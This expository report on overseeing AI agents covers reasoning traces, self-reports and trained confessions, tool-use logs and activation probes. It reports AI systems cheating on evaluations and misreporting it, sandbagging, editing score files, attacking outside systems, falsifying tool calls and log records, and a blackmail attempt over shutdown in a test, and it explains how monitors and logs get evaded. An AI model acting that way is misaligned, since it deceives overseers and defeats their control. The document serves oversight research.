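To save time and money, a deployer may choose a low reasoning setting or instruct the model to be brief, and a developer may penalise long traces during training. Shortening the reasoning in these ways can lose more evidence than summarising it, because even the provider has no fuller version to consult. Korbak and colleagues also warn that a length penalty might cause a model to skip important reasoning steps. Under such a penalty, the billing agent might write only "Update test, run suite", which contains no more evidence than the invented summary.

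A shortened trace can still read smoothly. For *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, researchers at Google DeepMind took traces from problems that a model had solved and damaged them in various ways, such as deleting random paragraphs or having a language model find and remove an important step. Coverage scores fell substantially, but the remaining text was often as legible as before. A monitor should therefore check whether the written steps are enough to reach the answer, because a gap may not be noticeable otherwise.

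When the researchers scored unedited traces from five models on hard problems, average coverage was above 95% for every model, so large gaps were rare. However, deleting steps from a finished trace only roughly imitates how a model would write a shorter one. A model under pressure to write less might omit only the steps it can do without writing them down, or it might develop a shorthand that few readers understand.

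### Asking the model afterwards

Any customer can ask an agent what it did without special access. But the model may not have its earlier reasoning when it replies. Under the rules Anthropic published for Claude 4 in June 2025, the API removed earlier reasoning from the model's input once the user sent a new message. If a customer then asked why Claude had changed a file, Claude answered with access to the change but not to the reasoning behind it. Newer Claude models can keep earlier reasoning.

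AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, compares models' self-reports with what they had done. According to CyberScoop, the five models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* reports that AISI ran each model 475 times. The task was to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within set rules. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or broke the rules. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

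All five models that AISI tested tried to cheat. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software in case it leaked the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which would be about 67 of its 475 runs. In a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, one model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

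The models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating when AISI asked them about suspicious or prohibited actions, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often mentioned the action but said it was permitted. AISI says this may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding.

A self-report of that kind is still useful to someone who knows the rules. If the billing agent says it changed the expected value in a test and considers this acceptable, the company can disagree. A supervisor will probably learn more by asking which files the agent changed and which systems it contacted than by asking whether it did anything wrong. The agent can still lie about its actions, but the company can check the reply against the agent's tool-use log, whereas the agent's opinion of its own conduct is much harder to check.

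The reasoning traces did not reliably reveal the cheating either. Models often wrote nothing about it, and Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the step that AISI flagged. In some other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

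AISI used a language model to identify cheating from both the reasoning and the actions, and checked this monitor against examples that people had found. The figures leave out any cheating the monitor missed, so AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. For the same reason, the results do not show how honestly models report cheating that leaves few signs.

Models can also confess to things they have not done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models about traits they had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. On four such traits, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, wrongly admitted the trait in 17.5 to 20% of answers. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. If Llama's rate carried over to questions about finished runs, the 9,990 good runs in the earlier example would produce about 1,750 to 2,000 false confessions.

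Asking a model in advance how it would behave is even less useful. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read an abstract description of a situation and predicted their own behaviour. The average correlation between their predictions and their actual behaviour was 0.04, and they tended to understate harmful behaviour. This is weak evidence about reports made just after a run, when the model can consult the record in its input, but it is a reason not to accept an agent's general assurances about itself.

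A false assurance can also mislead a monitor that has the full trace. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven monitors 82 physics solutions that contained errors and reached wrong answers. Telling the monitors that the wrong answer was known to be correct lowered the share of solutions they flagged by 39 percentage points, compared with giving them no reference answer. The researchers supplied that assurance, and one from the agent itself might have less effect. Still, anyone who adds a self-report to a monitor's evidence should label it as an unverified claim by the agent.

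### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report more honestly on its own answers. After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a confession, a report in a set format. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. During training, a separate model scores the confession for honesty. This score has no effect on the reward for the original answer, so the model can earn a reward for admitting that it cheated without losing any reward it got for cheating.

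The scoring model does not know for certain what happened, so the trained model could in principle earn the reward with a convincing lie. In Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, OpenAI researchers argue that honesty is usually easier. Let *h* be the probability that a false denial deceives the scorer, and *v* the probability that the scorer accepts a true admission. If success earns the same reward in both cases, honesty pays better on average when

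*v* > *h*.

An agent that has tampered with a test can point to the line it changed, which makes *v* high. The argument is weaker when misconduct leaves little evidence. For example, a model that deliberately gave a wrong answer would struggle to prove that it knew the right one.

One of OpenAI's experiments supports the argument. The researchers trained the model on writing tasks with strict word counts and used a weak scorer that was bad at counting. The model learned to deceive the scorer by putting the required word count after each sentence, whatever the true length. The same scorer judged the confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

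OpenAI reports that, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the probability that the model disobeyed and did not confess was 4.4%. As worded, this is a share of all runs, so the share of disobedient runs that the model failed to confess depends on how often it disobeyed. That share would be 8.8% if the model disobeyed in half of the runs, and 44% if it disobeyed in a tenth. OpenAI says that most failures to confess came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed, rather than an attempt to mislead.

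Barak and colleagues found that a later training run made the model more likely to admit bad behaviour on most tests and changed its confessions little when it had behaved well. On a sandbagging test, the confessions appeared to get worse. In most of the failures the researchers inspected, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under a score that would have prevented its deployment, so a supervisor would not learn that it had a motive.

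The researchers also gave confessions to monitors in OpenAI's monitorability tests. In many cases a monitor with the confession did worse than one with the reasoning trace, although confessions improved the score in some. Barak and colleagues point out that the comparison was not ideal, because many of these tests check whether a hint influenced the answer, while confessions cover broken instructions. One clear advantage of confessions is that they worked in OpenAI's tests even when the model had written no reasoning.

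Their fixed format also limits them. A model may answer honestly about the instructions it knows and never mention a problem nobody thought to ask about. The billing company's unwritten ban on month-end changes would not appear in the agent's list of instructions, so the agent could honestly report full compliance.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that OpenAI's method of training a model to report honestly changes the same parameters that the model uses for its tasks, which could in theory reduce its performance. The paper instead trains a separate honest persona in a small set of added parameters. These stay switched off while the model works, so by design the training leaves the main model's behaviour unchanged.

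Confessions come after the run, which may be too late to prevent damage. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever they secretly pursued a forbidden side task. In simulated tests, far fewer successful attacks went undetected, and agents seldom reported themselves when they had done nothing wrong. The method was less reliable when instructions presented the side task as routine work. An ordinary monitor often caught different attacks from those the agents reported, and the two together were harder to evade than either alone.

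## Tool-use logs

A company can check some of an agent's claims about a run if it has kept a tool-use log, which records the commands, calls and messages the agent sent and the results it received. The company does not need the provider's permission to keep one, because most calls run on systems controlled by the company or its suppliers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that AI systems' work can be easier to audit than equivalent human work, because the systems generate extensive logs and other intermediate records. Whether this is true of a particular agent depends on what its log contains and whether the agent could have altered it.

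### What a usable log contains

In the invented example, the billing agent changed a test's expected value so that the test would pass. A usable log of that edit would have eight parts.

| Part | Invented entry | What an investigator could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 30 March, 14:02:07 | Whether the edit came before or after the test failed |
| Agent identity | Billing agent, run 212 | Which of several agents made the edit |
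| Call | Edit file | What kind of action the agent took |
| Arguments | The test file, the old value and the new value | Whether the agent changed the tax calculation or only the test |
| Result | "File saved" | Whether the edit succeeded |
| Permissions | May edit any billing file; may not release software | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
| Messages to other agents | "Test updated, ready for review" | Whether another agent requested the edit or knew of it |
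| Resulting change | One line differs; the test now passes | Whether the files match what the tool reported |

The permissions entry would show that the agent had the right to edit the file, but the time would show that it did so in the last week of the month, when the company forbids changes.

A tool-use log can be misleading if it omits the arguments and results of commands. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents issued commands that could have destroyed parts of the company's cloud systems. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that every one of these commands carried the setting "DryRun=True", which makes the system simulate an action without performing it. From the command names alone, the agents would have appeared to be trying to destroy those systems. Hugging Face also said that most of the agents' actions failed, so a log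 without results would have made the attack look much more successful than it was.

A tool's reply may omit some of what the tool changed, so a separate record of changes is also needed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) includes silent edits and deletions among the risks of agents. If the billing agent runs a script that tidies a folder and also deletes an invoice, the tool's reply may show only that the script finished. Comparing the folder before and after would reveal the missing invoice.

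### Where to capture the log

The software that runs the agent can record each call as the model wrote it, together with the reply. Logs are easiest to capture there, and it is the only one of the three places where a call can readily be linked to the model's reasoning. But when a call runs a script, the software may record only the command and not what the script does.

The tool itself can keep a second record. A database, for example, can log every change it makes, including changes that a script requested. But the log may identify only the account that made each request, and several agents may share an account. Network equipment can keep a third record, showing which machine contacted which, when, and how much data passed between them. Encryption usually hides the content, but the network record can still show a connection to an outside server that the agent's own software never logged.

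A log captured outside the agent's environment is better evidence because the agent would have to break into another system to change it. Many agents can edit files on the machine where they work, which may include their own logs. An investigator can also compare the outside log with the agent's own. If the agent's software recorded one query and the database recorded forty, one of the records is wrong or the agent reached the database without going through that software.

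This independence can weaken without a break-in. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that if AI systems help write the software that later monitors and logs their actions, oversight becomes part of what an AI system could attack.

Gaps weaken even an honest log. Suppose that a log holds a share *c* of an agent's actions and has lost the rest at random. The chance that it still holds at least one of *k* incriminating actions is

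1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*.

If *c* is 90% and losses are random, the log will hold a single incriminating action 90% of the time and at least one of three such actions 99.9% of the time. But losses are seldom random. A crash usually removes a continuous stretch of the log, so three related actions within a minute may all be lost. Truncation can also remove evidence, such as a customer's password that the agent found near the end of a long result when the software keeps only the beginning. If the result is missing altogether, an investigator can tell that the agent asked for the data but not whether it received any.

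### The records behind the Hugging Face investigation

The attack on Hugging Face tested such records at an unusual scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a practice target in a prescribed way. The test's developers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the targets. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to deceive the automated scorer. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they discovered they could leave messages in an internal software repository. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

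For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the agents had done and why. Their two main sources were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and full reasoning trace. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes this.

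The investigators' findings depended on how OpenAI selected the transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators traced a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them and found that most of the messages about the attack came from agents outside this set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators did not learn that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts until they had this larger set.

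The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators found moments when an agent happened to see the current time and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from their neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, because the method works poorly where an agent rarely saw the time. Such errors could change the apparent order of events, including which agent appears to have invented a technique and which copied it.

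Many transcripts also had gaps. Some ended early, and others had lost a stretch when the agent's environment reset to an earlier state. To measure the losses, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but recorded only a little over 90% of it. With no author found for one message in 100, the true share of messages with missing authors could plausibly be as high as about 5%.

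A reset had erased one agent's record of writing two of the sampled messages, but the messages survived on the board, which shows the value of keeping a second record in a different place. The board record was also incomplete, because OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July while dealing with a security problem. The investigators saw only one transcript from before then.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained a falsified tool call, in which the agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to convince the scorer that they had beaten their targets in the prescribed way, and they wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments in falsification, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

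Agents also edited and deleted log files inside their own environments. This did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. The falsified calls did affect the transcripts, because the agents had taken control of part of the system that ran their commands. Preventing an agent from editing a log is therefore not enough if the agent can control what gets recorded in it. Records from the tools the commands were supposed to reach might have exposed the falsified calls.

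### What the actions and messages established

The investigators could learn much about the attack from the agents' actions and messages to one another. The messages showed that the agents divided the work, with one agent sending hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents also showed some restraint. An agent that had found someone's email credentials asked the board whether it should write to a researcher for access to a dataset. Another agent objected, and the first appears to have dropped the idea.

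Some deception was also visible without any reasoning text. One agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private software under the title "Draft: CI diagnostics", as if it were a routine check. Anyone who compared the title with the change itself could see that the title was false.

The messages did not reliably show which agent had written them, because any agent could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to add cryptographic signatures, and 19 agents had published keys by the end of 13 July. The investigators matched most names to agents by finding the same messages in the transcripts. They also needed the transcripts to understand the messages, many of which were terse strings of capitals and abbreviations. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

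The two companies also did not at first connect their evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that the company had detected the intrusion itself and that an autonomous AI system had carried it out. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI identified the attack on its own repository on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then realised that the two incidents were the same.

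### What needed the reasoning text

The agents' motive was harder to establish. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, recovered from logs of a computing environment the agents had used. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

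The investigators had a language model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the attack's busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or other runs as the main motive for about 30%. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, and the two motives often overlapped. Hugging Face's inference was therefore reasonable and partly right, but it could have led to the wrong remedy, because moving the solutions elsewhere would not have stopped an agent that wanted to know how the scorer worked.

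The reasoning also showed what the agents knew. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Its actions would have looked the same if it had believed the attack was part of the task. Another agent judged the activity on the board malicious and stayed out of it, while a log of its actions would have shown only that it was doing something else. The actions were enough to establish that no agent warned a human, but only the reasoning showed that between three and six had considered doing so.

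Agents' unfulfilled intentions were also visible mainly in their reasoning. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, about three times the share that succeeded. The investigators found no evidence that agents had manipulated their reasoning traces to fool the scorer, so in this case the traces were in some ways more trustworthy than the record of actions.

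Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol was also the model used by about 5% of the attacking agents. It often described events from the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and its account of the mislabelled software change did not make clear that the change was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that Sol had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

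### Misconduct that actions can and cannot reveal

An action is good evidence of misconduct when a rule forbids it whatever the reason. If the billing agent logs in to the payroll system without permission, the login record and the list of permissions are enough to show that it broke the rule. The agent's explanation might still affect how the company responds.

A weakened test is less clear, because the log shows the edit but not whether it was wrong. The company would have to compare the new expected value with the tax rules, which takes more work but can answer the question without any reasoning text. A monitor that checks only whether tests pass would record a success. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that agents may cut corners to complete a task, and that flaws become harder to notice the more smoothly a system works.

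When an agent deliberately does poor research, the log may contain no forbidden action and no wrong value. Suppose the company asks its agent to compare two methods of predicting late payments. The agent tunes the first carefully, runs the second once with unsuitable settings, and reports that the first is better. Every command is ordinary, and an expert who read the log might notice the unequal treatment but could not tell whether the agent was biased or careless.

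Logs from many runs can help with this. Suppose an expert finds ten such mistakes and nine of them favour the same method. If honest mistakes were equally likely to favour either method, nine or more of the ten would favour that one about 1% of the time. This would be good evidence of a bias, though not of its cause. Taylor lists detecting such diffuse patterns, logging and incident response as neglected areas of oversight research.

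### Whether watching actions is enough

Taylor considers action-only monitoring a minimum for oversight, but not sufficient on its own. The experts UK AISI interviewed disagreed about whether added safeguards could make it sufficient. According to UK AISI, the answer affects how much developers can rely on such safeguards and how much they need stronger evidence in advance that the model itself is aligned.

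The argument for concentrating on actions is that actions cause the harm. A planned theft takes no money until the agent makes a transfer, which must go through the payment system whatever the agent wrote beforehand. A company can limit the amount of any transfer without knowing the agent's motives. Reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Science News' *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* reports on research suggesting that monitoring can work less well when it relies mainly on the reasoning. In the AISI simulation described earlier, GPT-6.2 Astra missed far more violations when it had the full trace than when it saw only the actions.

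This argument is convincing for actions that a company can define in advance and stop in time. It is weaker when the harm lies in the quality of the work, as in the biased comparison, because there is no single step to block. It also depends on the monitor judging an action before the damage is done. A transfer may be irreversible, and a plan in the trace would have given an earlier warning. Monitors with the full trace usually catch more, so a company that has the trace should not discard it just because some traces are misleading.

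There is also little public evidence about how well monitoring works in practice. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines systems that review agents' records after the fact. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag artificial examples of attacks. Later filters may discard some of those examples, and Anthropic does not publish how many reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every run that employees independently flag. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misconduct.

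### Logging standards and the EU AI Act

Common formats make it easier to combine logs from different suppliers. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises records of software activity, has published conventions for AI agents that include standard names for the agent, the tool and the call. The conventions make the arguments and results of tool calls optional because these may contain sensitive information. A log that follows them could therefore show that an agent edited a test but not what it changed.

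Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after release and monitor its operation. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for certain biometric identification systems, which must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

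These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that only repairs billing software would normally fall outside both groups, so its deployer would have to decide for itself what to log. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 does not specify whether the agent's software, the tool or the network should capture the events.

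## Internal activations

A tool-use log may not show whether an agent biased a comparison through carelessness or to favor one method. If the agent also wrote no reasoning, no text can settle the question. But the company that runs the model can still examine its internal activations, the numbers the model computed while producing each command.

### What activations are

As a transformer processes a token, each layer reads a vector of several thousand numbers and adds its results to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes this vector as a memory that all the layers share. At the first layer, it holds little more than the token's identity. In the middle layers, it holds what the model has inferred from the context, such as the language of a passage or whether some code contains a bug. By the last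 layer, it holds the model's prediction of the next token.

A concept usually corresponds to a direction, a pattern across many of the numbers in the vector. A single number seldom means anything on its own. The activation lies further along the direction when the concept is more strongly present. A probe finds one such direction and measures the activation along it.

### How a linear probe works

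Suppose the provider of the billing agent wants to detect when the agent changes a test to hide a fault. The provider collects runs in which the agent did this, labeled 1, and runs in which it did not, labeled 0. It then passes the runs through the model and saves the vector *h* for every token at one layer, often near the middle.

The probe consists of a list of weights *w*, one for each number in *h*, and a single number *b*, called the bias. Its output for one token is

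*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The product *w*·*h* multiplies each number in *h* by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ turns the total, including *b*, into a value between 0 and 1. With only two numbers, *h* = (2, −1), *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the output is about 0.82.

Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them to reduce the average of

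−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *y* is the label. This quantity is large when the probe is confident and wrong. Only *w* and *b* change, and the model stays as it was.

A run contains thousands of tokens, so the provider also needs a rule for combining their scores, known as pooling. It might average *w*·*h* + *b* over all the tokens before applying the sigmoid, or take the highest value. The provider then chooses a threshold using labelled runs held out of training, and the probe flags any run that scores above that threshold. With a lower threshold, the probe misses fewer bad runs but raises more false alarms.

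A probe adds very little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. For a vector of 8,192 numbers, the probe adds 8,192 multiplications per token, while the model performs billions.

### What each step can get wrong

Labeling the training data is the hardest part of building a probe to detect an intention. If reviewers label a run as concealment whenever the repaired software turns out to be faulty, they will include honest failures, and the probe may learn to detect difficult repairs instead. If they take the labels from the reasoning trace, runs in which the agent left out its reason will be labeled innocent, so the probe would learn from the same omissions it was supposed to make up for.

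A provider can get more reliable labels by instructing the agent to hide the fault in some runs. But the probe may then detect the instruction and miss an agent that hides a fault without being told to. The probe may also learn any other feature that happens to separate the bad runs from the good ones. For example, if the agent opened a test file in every bad run and in none of the good ones, a probe that detects test files would get a perfect score. The usual remedy is to add harmless examples that closely resemble the bad ones, such as honest updates to outdated tests.

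Even a probe without this flaw finds only a correlation. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe may recover information that a model encodes but does not use. For example, if an agent read a comment in a file about a test having become weaker, its activations might encode that information even though the comment had no effect on what the agent did.

A probe is also specific to one version of one model. Further training can shift the direction the probe relies on, and the probe cannot work on a model whose vectors have a different length. A provider that updates the billing agent has to test the probe again, because a broken probe may stop raising alarms, just as a working one would if the agent had improved. The threshold can fail in a similar way when real runs differ from the runs used to set it.

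### Google's probes for cyber misuse

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind, meant to detect users who asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The main obstacle was that real use differed from the training data. The team trained the probes on 3,175 examples, mostly short prompts, and tested them on several kinds of prompt that were absent or rare in training. Some test prompts hid a harmful request in a huge amount of code. The comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

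Average pooling fails on such prompts because a 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of the text and hardly moves the average. Taking the highest value avoids this dilution, but a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has many chances to produce one high score. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it also missed most of the long attacks when trained on short prompts.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. They compared it with simpler probes and with text monitors, which were Gemini models that read the prompt and judged it. These are some of the results:

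| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several messages missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
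| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By this measure, the selected probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than the probe in the full results, although the uncertainty is wide and one caption in the paper describes the probe as better than language models. The probe did better than Flash on long attacks and much worse on attacks spread over several messages or rewritten as stories.

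Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem of length, with a weighted error of 2.4%, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short prompts. A better pooling rule achieved nearly the same result without the extra resources.

The choice of threshold also mattered. When the team gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight, the ten-token design flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 70% of the rewritten attacks instead of 42%.

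If 10 in 10,000 prompts were attacks, the same rate as the bad runs in the earlier example, only about 12% of the selected probe's alerts on short prompts would be correct. Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a text monitor. They used the probe's score for clear cases and sent prompts with middling scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, though again with wide uncertainty. They estimate that the combination can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt.

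Google has since put probes based on this work into its public Gemini service. This is good evidence that probes are practical, but for a narrower task than monitoring an agent. The tests examined only what users sent, not the model's reasoning or output. An expert can label a request as harmful by reading it, which isn't possible with an unwritten intention. Kramár and colleagues also say that their probes do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

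### Whether the model has already decided

Researchers can also use probes to test whether a reasoning trace contributes to the answer, by training one to predict the final answer from activations partway through the trace. If the probe succeeds long before the conclusion appears in the text, the model may have computed the answer early and generated the rest of the trace as a justification.

Young cites a 2026 paper by Boppana and colleagues, who found with probes that models often commit to an answer early in their reasoning and keep writing. Young also cites Ye and colleagues, who found that reasoning influences the answer less and less after a point 70 to 85% of the way through.

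An early prediction does not prove that the rest of the trace had no effect on the answer. The model might have leaned towards an answer but would have changed it if a later check had failed. The probe might also have learned which answers are likely for a certain kind of question, without detecting any decision by the model. Altering the later steps, as in the faithfulness tests described earlier, would be a stronger test. Evidence of an early decision is a reason for a monitor to give less weight to the later arguments in a trace, but not to an admission of cheating.

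### Turning activations into words

A probe detects only what someone trained it to detect. Other methods translate activations into text, so an investigator can look for things nobody thought to label.

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which finds words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. They calculate how a tiny change in the vector *h* at layer *ℓ* and token *t* would change the final layer's vector at that token and every later one. They then average these effects over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

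*J*_*ℓ* = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_*ℓ*,*t*, for *t*′ ≥ *t*.

The result is a table of numbers, or matrix, for each layer. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by its layer's matrix and pass the result through the model's final step, which scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring entries form the readout. Averaging over many prompts picks out concepts the model is generally ready to express, not just those it happened to express in one context.

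In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The word "realistic" appeared in the readout as the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values. Gurnee and colleagues think "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the data look plausible. The case closely resembles that of the billing agent changing a test, where the readout might reveal a motive that the agent had not written down. However, "manipulation" is also an ordinary word for processing data, so the readout is more convincing alongside the false values than alone.

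The researchers also tested whether such readouts reflect something that affects behaviour. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional job as an email assistant. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before the model had written anything. The researchers then removed the directions for these and related words from the activations and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

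| Result | Activations unchanged | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% of runs | 3% of runs |
| Model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the activations changed what the model did. It suggests that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in the scenario depended on the model recognising that it was being tested. In most of the altered runs it still refused to blackmail anyone, often on ethical grounds. The researchers had put the model into a state it would not normally reach, so the 7% is not an estimate of how often it would resort to blackmail in real use.

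In another experiment, the researchers read the activations of models trained to misbehave. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the readings at the start of the replies contained words such as "secretly" and "fraud" for models trained towards cheating, but hardly at all for a model without this training. The contrast is encouraging, but 40 prompts are too few to establish the low false alarm rate that a monitor needs. Even if none of the 40 produced a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%.

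The lens lists single words or fragments without showing how they relate, so a reader who saw "delete", "test" and "user" could not tell whether the user had asked for the deletion. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the patterns that the lens picks out account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues warn that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass these patterns altogether.

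### Longer explanations

Other methods produce whole sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. An investigator could ask such an oracle whether the billing agent was trying to hide something.

The oracle could answer correctly without having detected a hidden plan. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that. For example, if the agent had written that it hoped nobody would check, the oracle could recover that sentence. To show that an oracle adds anything to the trace, a test has to use information that the text does not contain.

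Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for questions with known answers. Their method trains two language models together. One turns an activation *h* into a description *z*, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If *r*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation, training reduces the average of

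‖*h* − *r*(*z*)‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the copy. A description that leaves out important information should make the copy worse.

Anthropic already uses these autoencoders in audits. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, they helped researchers find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that was not mentioned in its prompt or output. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) give this example and then test how much the descriptions help, using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

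In one test, researchers asked Qwen for facts that a model might pick up from a text without being able to report them: the author's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. They worded each question in 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the text. The descriptions therefore revealed information that Qwen had but did not report. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so descriptions have less to add when a strong model reads the text.

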